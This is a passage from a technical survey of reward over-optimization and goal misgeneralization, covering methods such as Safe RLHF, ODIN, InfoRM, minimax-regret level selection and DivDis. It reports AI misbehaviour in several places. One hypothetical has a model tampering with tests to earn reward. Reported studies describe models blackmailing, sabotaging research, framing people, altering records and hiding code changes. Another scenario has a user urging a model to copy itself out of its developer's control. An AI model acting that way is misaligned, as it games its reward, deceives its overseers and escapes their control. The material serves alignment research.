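Safe RLHF brought Llama3.2-3B's average harmfulness score, called "cost", far below zero, but nearly a quarter of its responses were still over the limit. RePO reduced that share to about one in twelve without lowering average helpfulness. It still does not guarantee that an individual response will be safe, and GPT-4 judged almost a third of the responses unsafe.

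*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later replacements for the average. HC-RLHF (2025) requires the safety limit to hold with high statistical confidence, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its mean.

### Over-optimization curves

To test whether a reward model stays accurate under optimization, researchers need to measure the true reward as they increase the optimization pressure. Human judgments are too expensive for this, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead. They treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward and trained smaller proxy models on its comparisons between pairs of answers.

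Gao and colleagues then optimized against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases, the gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy score continued to climb. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed these curves:

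$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. For best-of-n sampling, the reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ with a value of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles both the peak reward and the distance at which it occurs.

Larger reward models and more data gave higher gold rewards, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold reward at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-n sampling did for a similar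 gain, so the same distance can mean different amounts of optimization under different methods.

Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 era. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated them with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They also derived how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, $M$:

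$$\text{gain}\le\sigma_R\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $\sigma_R$ is the spread of true rewards among possible responses, and $p$ is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. The formula treats true rewards as independent draws from a bell curve. The best of $N$ such draws is typically about $\sigma_R\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average, and $M$ comparisons provide information about at most $2M$ responses.

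Beyond a certain point, more optimization is useless without more data, and the limit rises slowly as data is added. Squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 600 to 360,000, raises the limit by only about 41 percent. The same relationship means the allowed KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward closely followed the square root of $\log M$, which explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation when the labels contained no noise. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, but growth in direct proportion to $M$ fitted badly. The square-root fit was only slightly worse when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

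These tests selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and a model supplied all the labels. They covered only ordinary reward models with a single score, so they provide a baseline for the designs below but no evidence about them. The label noise was also random, and more data averages that out. But if annotators consistently favor long answers, a reward model trained on more comparisons learns that preference more precisely.

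### Removing a known shortcut

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, try to remove the preference for length. Their reward model has two output layers, or *heads*, that share the rest of the network. One head scores quality and the other scores length. During training, the sum of the two scores has to predict which answer people preferred. A second part of the loss pushes the length head's score to correlate with the number of tokens and the quality head's score not to:

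$$\bigl|\rho(R_{\text{quality}},\text{length})\bigr|-\rho(R_{\text{length}},\text{length})$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. A third part keeps the two heads' weights at right angles to each other, so they use different features from the shared network. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality head and discards the length head.

Length helps predict which answer people will choose. In the test data, people preferred the longer answer in 66 percent of pairs. The length head captures this information so that the quality head can learn from the content.

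With ODIN, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy at predicting people's choices fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent. Accuracy was still much lower when people had preferred the shorter answer. ODIN scored that answer higher 45.4 percent of the time, compared with 39.3 percent for the standard reward model, and both are worse than guessing. One possible reason is that ODIN measures correlation across batches that mix different prompts. Scores can be uncorrelated with length across a mixed batch and still be higher for the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

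Chen and colleagues also trained policies based on Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model. To avoid crediting a policy for length, they compared policies whose answers had similar average lengths. GPT-4 rated the policies trained with ODIN higher, and so did eight college students, who judged answers to 60 prompts in each comparison. A simple penalty on length also helped, but less.

ODIN requires designers to know which feature is misleading and be able to measure it. An authoritative tone or a fabricated citation is harder to measure than length. Removing one shortcut also leaves others. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In its experiments, correcting for length changed the trade-off between answer quality and distance from the starting model,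 but over-optimization continued and may have worsened.

### Filtering out what the labels do not need

InfoRM does not require designers to name the shortcut. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, restrict how much information can pass from an answer to its score, a technique known as an *information bottleneck*. If $X$ is the text, $S$ its compressed representation and $Y$ the human preference, training maximizes

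$$I(S;Y)-\beta\,I(X;S\mid Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards information that predicts the preference, and the second penalizes everything else the representation retains about the text.

The network converts each answer into the mean and variance of a bell-shaped distribution, draws a random point from that distribution and computes the reward from that point. A penalty keeps each distribution close to a standard one that is the same for all answers. Keeping a detail of an answer moves its distribution away from the standard, so training keeps only the details that improve the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

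Miao and colleagues tested InfoRM in a simulation like that of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 1.4 billion and proxies of up to 1.4 billion. In some runs they deliberately mislabeled 25 percent of the comparisons. With an ordinary reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, the gold score fell late in training as the policy moved away from its starting point. With InfoRM of the same size, the score kept rising, both with and without the mislabeled data. This is good evidence within the range tested, but the score could still fall with further optimization.

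Over-optimized answers also appeared as outliers in the compressed representation. A statistic based on those outliers can signal when to stop training, even without a gold model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) keeps the same training objective.

The objective preserves only information that helps predict the labels. It can therefore retain a misleading feature that predicts people's choices, as length does in 66 percent of ODIN's test pairs. It can also lose a safety-critical distinction that rarely affects those choices. If only one comparison in 10,000 depends on whether a program altered its own tests, preserving that information barely improves the average prediction, so a strong bottleneck may discard it. A separate cost model trained on its own safety labels is better suited to such a distinction, if those labels have been collected.

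### Ensembles, weight averages and rubrics

An *ensemble* scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores, for example by taking the average or the lowest. This reduces errors that differ from one model to another. *Weight averaging* averages the parameters of several reward models into a single model that takes no more compute to run than any one of them.

The obvious objection is that models trained on the same comparisons will make the same mistakes. If each model's error has variance $v$ and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, the average of $k$ models has an error variance of

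$$v\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

If the models' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, averaging five models reduces the variance to 68 percent of its original value, and no number of models can reduce it below 60 percent. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the models share in full, such as the same tendency to overrate long answers. Taking the lowest score helps only if at least one model penalizes the fault.

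The results so far are consistent with this objection. According to Chen and colleagues' review of earlier work, Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* used an ensemble as a baseline in April 2026 and found only a limited gain in true reward over the starting policy. Neither result shows how much the models' errors overlapped, so shared errors are only a plausible explanation. Chen and colleagues also cite work by Ramé and colleagues in which weight averaging made reward models more robust to unfamiliar inputs and reduced hacking.

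A *rubric* also separates requirements, by giving an AI judge a list of criteria to check. If designers add up the results, the old trade-off returns, because an answer that fails the safety criterion can make up for it on the others. Designers can avoid this by requiring every answer to meet the safety criterion, but the judge can still be wrong about whether an answer does. Wang and colleagues include rubric grading among the kinds of evaluation that models can exploit, and Wahi points out that a verdict also depends on how the judge interprets the rubric.

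Wahi's production system suggests one advantage of separate scores. Its prompt adopted vocabulary that the judge favored, and the exploit was visible because the judge's pass rate rose while precision at finding defects stayed flat. An average of the two would have looked like progress. However, this one case doesn't test whether rubrics withstand more optimization than a single score.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

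All these designs produce a better proxy, and training then treats it as correct. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* instead takes the proxy as given and builds on Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of hacking. It assumes that the true reward could be any function with a known correlation $r$ to the proxy under the reference policy. Training looks for the policy that does best if the true reward is the worst member of this set, $\mathcal{R}_r$:

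$$\max_\pi\ \min_{R\in\mathcal{R}_r}\ J(\pi,R)$$

The inner minimum has an exact solution. Let $\tilde R$ be the proxy, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy. Any true reward in the set, rescaled the same way, then has the form

$$R=r\tilde R+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$$

where $Z$ is an unknown part that has no correlation with the proxy under the reference policy. The first part improves whenever the proxy does. In the worst case, $Z$ is lowest exactly where the new policy has increased its visits for reasons that the proxy reward does not account for. This turns the problem into maximizing a single regularized objective:

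$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R]^2}$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how much the policy's visit frequencies $\mu_\pi$ differ from the reference policy's. Subtracting the squared proxy gain removes the part of the change that follows the proxy directly, so the penalty applies only to the rest.

Suppose $r$ is 0.6, which makes the second coefficient 0.8. A policy with a proxy gain of 1 and a $\chi^2$ of 1.25 scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A policy with a proxy gain of 2 and a $\chi^2$ of 8 scores 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4. Ordinary training would favor the second policy because its proxy gain is larger, but the first scores higher under the robust objective. If the assumed correlation is right, the first policy is also guaranteed to improve on the reference policy by at least 0.2 standard deviations of the true reward.

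The penalty is especially strong for behavior that was rare under the reference policy. Raising the frequency of an action from 20 to 30 percent adds about 0.06 to $\chi^2$, while raising it from 0.1 to 10 percent adds about 9.8. This makes it harder for a policy to discover and amplify rare exploits, but it discourages rare good behavior just as much. If the reference policy never takes an action, the correlation provides no information about that action's true reward, and the guarantee does not cover policies that take it.

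A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and distance between cars in a traffic simulation. Training then uses the worst set of weights instead of the worst arbitrary reward function. This is less pessimistic, and designers can see from the resulting weights which requirement a policy is most likely to sacrifice.

The paper tested the general version in five environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a tomato-watering grid world, and language-model training with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. It mainly compared the new method with ORPO, an earlier method by Laidlaw and colleagues that also penalizes $\chi^2$ but does not subtract the squared proxy gain. The new method had better worst-case returns than ORPO and remained competitive on the true reward. In the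 language-model test, its worst-case return was also higher than the ensemble's.

The competitive true rewards are more informative than the advantage in worst-case return, which is expected from a method that maximizes it. They show that the extra caution lowered true reward only slightly, if at all. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, the researchers also scored the trained policies on 1,000 randomly drawn rewards at each of several correlations. The general version had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. The version based on known features lost some of its advantage when the evaluation included features missing from training.

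ORPO uses a second network to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each situation than the reference policy does. When that network had too little training, ORPO's policies still visited situations that the reference policy never visited. Training the network longer reduced those visits and improved ORPO's worst-case results.

Choosing $r$ is harder, because designers cannot measure the proxy's correlation with a reward they do not know. The researchers tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. This procedure does not reveal the actual correlation, and if the chosen value exceeds it, the guarantee no longer applies and the true reward may be lower than the calculated worst case.

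## Training on cases where the proxy and the intended goal disagree

Training on cases where the proxy and the intended goal disagree can keep a system from learning the proxy, but such cases may be rare or hard to find. Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out how rare they can be before ordinary training may ignore them, and tested methods that search for them automatically.

A *level* is one possible training situation, such as one arrangement of walls, mouse and cheese in the cheese maze. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the top-left corner. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns a true return more than $C$ below the best possible. For example, if the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse that goes to the top-left corner and stays there is optimal for the proxy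 but earns no true return.

A share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing. The rest are non-distinguishing. The risk is greatest when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1.

### Average return hides rare failures

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average return over the training levels. Since real training rarely finds the exact optimum, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it can end at any policy within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best average. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Their first theorem states that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy pursues the proxy perfectly in use and satisfies

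$$V_{\text{train}}(\pi)\ge V^*_{\text{train}}-\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad V_{\text{use}}(\pi)< V^*_{\text{use}}-\beta C$$

Here $V$ is the policy's average true return and $V^*$ is the best achievable average. The proof constructs such a policy, which loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. In use, it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of the levels.

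Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 percent, $C$ is 0.9 and every level in use is distinguishing. A pure corner-seeker then loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.9 in use. The theorem shows only that training may end at such a policy. Simplicity bias is a reason to expect this outcome, because it favors the corner rule among policies with nearly equal returns.

### Minimizing the worst regret

The alternative is to judge a policy by its regret under the least favorable distribution of levels, $\Lambda$:

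$$\min_\pi\ \max_\Lambda\ G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

This objective is called *minimax regret*. An *adversary* is a program that chooses levels to maximize regret. If a mouse has learned to seek the corner, the adversary can give it only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the mouse's regret is close to 1.

The second theorem states that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum also stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in use:

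$$V_{\text{use}}(\pi)\ge V^*_{\text{use}}-\varepsilon$$

Because the policy observes the whole level, a single policy could in principle act optimally in every level. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of it has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under any distribution. This result does not depend on the share $\alpha$, and designers do not need to know what the proxy is. Conversely, a policy that is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every distribution must be within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum. If the adversary finds levels whose regret is up to $\eta$ below the maximum, the bound on regret grows to $\varepsilon+\eta$.

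The guarantee covers only shifts within the chosen set of levels. It also weakens when the policy cannot see everything relevant. Suppose that in some mazes the cheese is in one of two dead ends, the mouse cannot see which, and it has time to check only one. No policy can bring the worst-case regret below 0.5. A policy can then satisfy minimax regret even if its regret is as high as 0.5 in other mazes, including those where the cheese is in plain view. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement that would keep reducing regret in those other mazes.

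Choosing the levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret fails because the lowest returns come from mazes where walls block off the cheese, and the policy learns nothing from them. In experiments with this method, such mazes filled about 80 percent of the adversary's store for most training distributions, and the trained policies failed even in ordinary mazes. Selecting by regret avoids these mazes because regret is zero wherever no policy can succeed.

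### How the algorithms choose levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three training methods:

- **Domain randomization**, the standard method, draws fresh levels from a fixed distribution and trains on them. Distinguishing levels keep their original share.
- **Prioritized level replay** maintains a store of 4,096 levels. It alternates between drawing new levels, which it keeps if the current policy's regret in them is high, and training on stored ones. A rare distinguishing level can therefore supply many training episodes, but the method first has to draw it.
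- **ACCEL** also edits the levels it has just trained on and keeps edited copies with high regret. Each copy gets 12 small random changes, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, edits could copy a distinguishing level with variations but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

The last two methods depend on the regret in each level, which in turn depends on the best achievable return. In practice, they estimate regret by subtracting the current policy's average return in a level from the highest return recorded there during training. This estimate can miss levels where the true regret is high. If the mouse has never reached the cheese in some maze, the estimated regret is zero, even if the cheese is easy to reach.

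For comparison, the researchers computed exact regret with a program that solves each level. If the shortest path to the cheese takes $d$ steps, the best return is $0.999^{d-1}$, because later rewards count slightly less. Designers can rarely compute exact regret for real tasks, so these results indicate what better estimates could achieve.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that poor estimates may also lead the adversary to concentrate on levels where the policy does badly by chance, or to overlook levels the policy could learn from. An older estimate, based on the policy's predictions of its return, is also biased when the policy performs poorly.

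### What happened in the mazes

The experiments used three games on a 13-by-13 grid. The share of levels where the proxy and the intended goal disagree ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0 and 100 percent as baselines.

| Game | Proxy | Distinguishing levels | Share that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese placed at random | About 10% |
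| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys as well as opening chests | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 and 10 | About 10% |

Below these shares, policies trained with domain randomization still did well in ordinary levels. In distinguishing levels, they earned little true reward but did well on the proxy, so they were still competent but had misgeneralized the goal.

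The regret-based methods generally succeeded at lower shares. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them succeeded at 1 percent, and some at less. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three games at every positive share tested. Prioritized replay with estimated regret was generally the least robust of these methods. Even after successful training, the mouse could still fail when the cheese was in particular positions.

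ACCEL with estimated regret failed in Keys and Chests, where it did worse than domain randomization. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the policy seldom earns a high return there by chance. The best recorded return is therefore too low, which makes the estimated regret too small. ACCEL also copies levels, which seems to have made this worse by multiplying those that the faulty estimates favored. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), which aims to improve these estimates, notes that the theoretical guarantee applies once the policy and the adversary reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing alone. Practical training is not guaranteed to reach this equilibrium.

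Extra computation does not explain the advantage of regret-based methods. Their runs took about twice as long because they also evaluated levels without training on them. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers extended domain randomization from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. Domain randomization eventually succeeded at a share of 0.1 percent, but at lower shares it remained less robust than most regret-based methods after 200 million steps.

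The required share of cases where the proxy and the goal disagree also depends on how noticeable the proxy is. In Cheese on a Dish, the network received six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. With one copy of each, even domain randomization was fairly robust when few cases disagreed. Extra copies of the dish's position made domain randomization much more likely to misgeneralize but hardly affected the regret-based methods.

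In CoinRun, where the original agent ran past the coin, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved generalization, and larger shares helped more. They tested no smaller share above zero, so less than 2 percent might also have been enough. But 2 percent was too little for domain randomization in two of the three maze games, so the CoinRun figure does not apply generally.

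The variety of the distinguishing levels matters as well as their number. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes with the cheese at a random spot within a region around one corner. Going to the corner no longer always reached the cheese, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a similar test in which the distinguishing levels placed the cheese only near the corner. Agents trained with domain randomization did badly for every size of region, while those trained with regret-based methods sometimes learned to find cheese anywhere.

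Ideally, designers could predict from a training plan which goal an agent will learn. Little is known about how a sequence of training stages shapes that goal, according to *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The paper studies this question with more than 100 training pipelines, testing each in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

### Cases that training cannot reach

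When the training distribution contains no levels where the proxy and the intended goal disagree, prioritized replay and ACCEL have no such levels to repeat or copy. In that case, ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese to a random position. Designers therefore had to build a generator that could move the cheese, though they did not have to identify the corner as the proxy.

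Choosing levels differently cannot help if no accessible level distinguishes two goals. In that case, the formal result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* applies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that other approaches may then be needed, such as having the agent ask an expert in unfamiliar situations.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built language models that show how badly generalization can fail. They labeled the same multiple-choice science questions either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, on answers from two invented characters. Alice answered the A questions correctly and refused the B questions, while Bob did the opposite. The fine-tuned model answered as each character about half the time.

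The model then went through reinforcement learning on A questions only, with a reward for correct answers. It learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A questions and fell from 0.40 to 0 on B questions, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The model still had the knowledge to answer B questions, but training had selected a character who refused to use it on them.

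Barzdukas and colleagues also analyze an idealized mixture of fixed policies in which training changes only the weight $w_i$ of each one. Policies that earn less than the best reward in training eventually disappear. If policies $i$ and $j$ tie for the best reward $r^*$, their weights change according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_i}{w_j}=(w_i-w_j)(r^*-\bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the mixture's average reward. Whichever of the two starts with more weight increases its lead for as long as worse policies remain in the mixture. So if a proxy and the intended goal earn equal rewards in all training tasks, and the proxy is more common at the start, training strengthens its lead.

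The researchers gave another model questions marked with years from 2024 to 2027. Training on 2025 questions improved its answers for that year, but it still underperformed on 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 questions did not improve its answers for 2027. Retraining on recent cases can therefore leave a model unreliable on the next ones. The researchers designed these models to fail, so the results show that such failures are possible, not how often ordinary training produces them. If designers could train under both current and future year labels, a regret-maximizing adversary would have an obvious target. Designers cannot train on data from a future year, though they could try to simulate it.

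### Cases where the reward is wrong

The second theorem also requires the reward to be correct in the rare levels. If it is wrong there, seeking out high-regret levels can make the problem worse, because the adversary measures regret with the same faulty reward.

Suppose one coding task in a thousand has no solution but lets the model edit the tests, and the reward checks only whether the tests pass. An honest policy earns 0 on that task and tampering earns 1, so the honest policy has a measured regret of 1. Domain randomization would keep such tasks at one in a thousand, but a regret-maximizing adversary would fill training with them and teach the model to tamper. With the practical estimate of regret, the adversary could start doing this once the model had tampered successfully by accident. Designers would have to check the tasks the adversary selects, because they may reveal errors in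 the reward as well as in the policy.

### Language models as supervisors

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model both to find distinguishing cases and to judge behavior in them. They considered designers who can observe an agent in new mazes but have no reward there, or cannot change the training environment. The method has four steps:

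1. Train the maze agent for two-thirds of its training time with the cheese in or near one corner. Show GPT-4 Turbo 300 of its runs and ask how it might fail elsewhere.
2. Run the agent in the suggested mazes, here with the cheese placed anywhere, and record 158 runs.
3. Ask GPT-4 which run it prefers in each of 1,800 pairs, and train a reward model on the answers. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, because GPT-4 favored whichever run came second.
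4. Finish training in the original mazes with the new reward model.

GPT-4 identified the confusion between cheese and location in 80 percent of queries, but it also suggested other possible failures. In one published answer, the cheese's location was one of eight suggestions, and the researchers already knew which one mattered.

The method improved performance in mazes with randomly placed cheese for seven of the ten training region sizes and matched ordinary training for the other three. It gave no improvement when the cheese was always in the same spot during training, because the agent finished its training in mazes where reaching that spot always meant reaching the cheese. In those mazes, even a reward model that scored cheese above location could not train the agent to distinguish the two.

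GPT-4 solved only 10 percent of the mazes itself, but it was right 77 percent of the time when judging whether a run had reached the cheese. Guessing would have been right half the time. This is some evidence that a model can supervise tasks it cannot do, but checking whether a path reaches the cheese is far easier than judging whether a complex plan is safe.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect adversaries to improve as AI systems become more capable, which would make those adversaries better at finding or constructing rare failures. *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026) takes a step in this direction by having a language model analyze its own failures and change the settings of the program that generates its next training environment. A failure that earns full reward would be harder to find this way, because it would not lower the training score.

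### Broadening alignment training

For language models, *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes adding difficult decisions that chatbot training rarely covers. In one example, a user argues convincingly that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the model could influence people to run the world in ways most of them would prefer. The paper also proposes varying details that should not affect the decision, such as the setting and conversation length.

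The proposal compares this to teaching a network to recognize forks. A network trained on forks with three and five tines may also recognize one with four, but forks with two or six fall outside the range it has seen, so designers would include such edge cases and decide in advance how the system should treat them. The proposal's worry about lying to an intelligent system applies when these added lessons conflict with the rest of training. A model trained extensively to seek power, and then briefly to deny wanting it, might reason its way back to seeking power.

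The most detailed test comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to achieve its goals. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of chats without tools, while these tests let the model use tools and act on its own. The researchers concluded that gaps in safety training largely caused the models' failures on these tests.

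They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of added data and averaged the misalignment rate over the three types of dilemma:

| Added training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, model also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
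| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Showing the model the right action in situations nearly identical to the tests helped only a little. This may be because an action without a reason fits many rules, including narrow ones about that kind of scene. The advice data was much less similar to the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. It still worked as well as 28 times as much data from similar dilemmas. The quality of the advice data also mattered a great deal, and the rate rose to 19 percent when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model.

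Training on cases that resemble a test can also turn good performance on that test into a proxy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on synthetic dilemmas resembling a blackmail evaluation, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in that evaluation. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

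Varying irrelevant details of the training tasks helped too. The researchers took existing reinforcement learning tasks with harmful requests, added descriptions of tools that the model never needed, and used more varied system prompts. Scores on the dilemmas improved faster, by a small but significant amount, although the users' requests were unchanged. The researchers do not claim that any of these methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it.

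Other evidence on broader data is mixed. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples that followed a written set of ethical principles. Safety improved even in categories of harm that the researchers had removed from the training data. But the ranking of ethical approaches could change as the tests moved further from training, so the best approach on familiar cases may not be best on unfamiliar ones. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) trained models to detect misaligned behavior rather than to avoid it. More diverse training data reliably improved detection of scheming, but for some other kinds of failure it had little effect or made detection worse.

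None of these language-model studies measured regret or used an adversary to maximize it, so they test the effect of broader coverage but not the minimax guarantee. People chose the new cases, often after a failure revealed a gap in coverage. After progress in reducing blackmail, Anthropic explored other simulated deployments and found new failures, including agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabeled a transcript.

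## Learning several possible goals and choosing between them

Sometimes two goals fit every labeled training example equally well, and designers cannot get a reward for any case where the goals differ. More training on the same examples cannot show which goal the designers intended, but ordinary training still produces a system that pursues one of them, usually the simpler. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose own method needs correct rewards in some cases where the goals differ, suggest that future methods could treat the goal as undecided in those cases and still aim for safe behavior. One way is to learn several goals that fit the data and choose between them later, using a little extra information.

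### Diverse heads and a deciding label

Chest X-rays provide a real example. Many images of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain used to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain and then miss patients who have not been treated yet. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed a method called DivDis for such data. It trains one network with several output heads, using labeled training data and unlabeled data from the new situations. Each head has to predict the training labels, while a penalty pushes the heads apart on the unlabeled data:

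$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\bigr)$$

The first term is each head's error on the labeled data, and the second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabeled data. The third keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix $p(y)$, because a head could otherwise avoid the second term's penalty by giving the same answer every time. Lee and colleagues penalize mutual information instead of rewarding disagreement because a head that always contradicts another still relies on the same feature.

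Suppose the training set contains red circles labeled 1 and blue squares labeled 0, and the unlabeled set contains equal numbers of red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares. Two heads that both use color share one bit of information, while a color head and a shape head share none because color and shape are independent in the unlabeled set. These two are the only pair with no shared information among the rules based on color and shape that fit the training labels.

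Designers then label the cases on which the heads disagree most. For a red square, the color head predicts 1 and the shape head predicts 0, so one label is enough to choose between them. Labeling another red circle would not help, because both heads predict 1 for it.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on bird photographs in which, during training, waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. They scored each method by its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis reached 82.4 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for an ordinary ensemble of two models. Choosing the better of two independently trained models gave 36.0 percent, so most of the gain came from making the heads differ. With 4 labels from the new distribution, DivDis beat two methods that used 128. It did worse on CelebA, a dataset of faces, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0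 percent, compared with 81.1 percent for an earlier method tuned with group labels.

The result also depends on which unlabeled examples designers have. If the unlabeled set above contained only red squares and blue circles, the color and shape heads would always contradict each other. They would then share a full bit of mutual information, and DivDis would penalize the pair it should find. A related method, D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree*, rewards complete disagreement and works best on such data. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that a method's accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the mix of unlabeled examples moved away from the one that suited it. If the unlabeled data preserves the training correlation completely, neither method does better than chance.

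### Concept extrapolation in CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied the same idea to the agent that runs past the coin. Their algorithm, ACE, is meant to extend concepts learned in training to new environments, which they call *concept extrapolation*. The procedure had five steps:

1. Train an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end, and record which situations earned a reward.
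2. Let it explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without any reward, and save the images from the first 50 time steps.
3. Use ACE to compare these images with the training record and produce two candidate rewards. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
4. Show a person a typical high-scoring image for each candidate, and ask which is right.
5. Train the agent on the chosen reward for 100,000 steps in the new levels.

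The researchers then tested the agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple policy that keeps moving right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximizing the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the reward | 71.70% |

The first two scores are high because the coin often lies on the agent's path. Averaging the candidates added about 6 points to the standard agent's score without any human input, and the person's single choice added about 6 more. The final agent also turned back for coins it had passed, unlike the standard agent.

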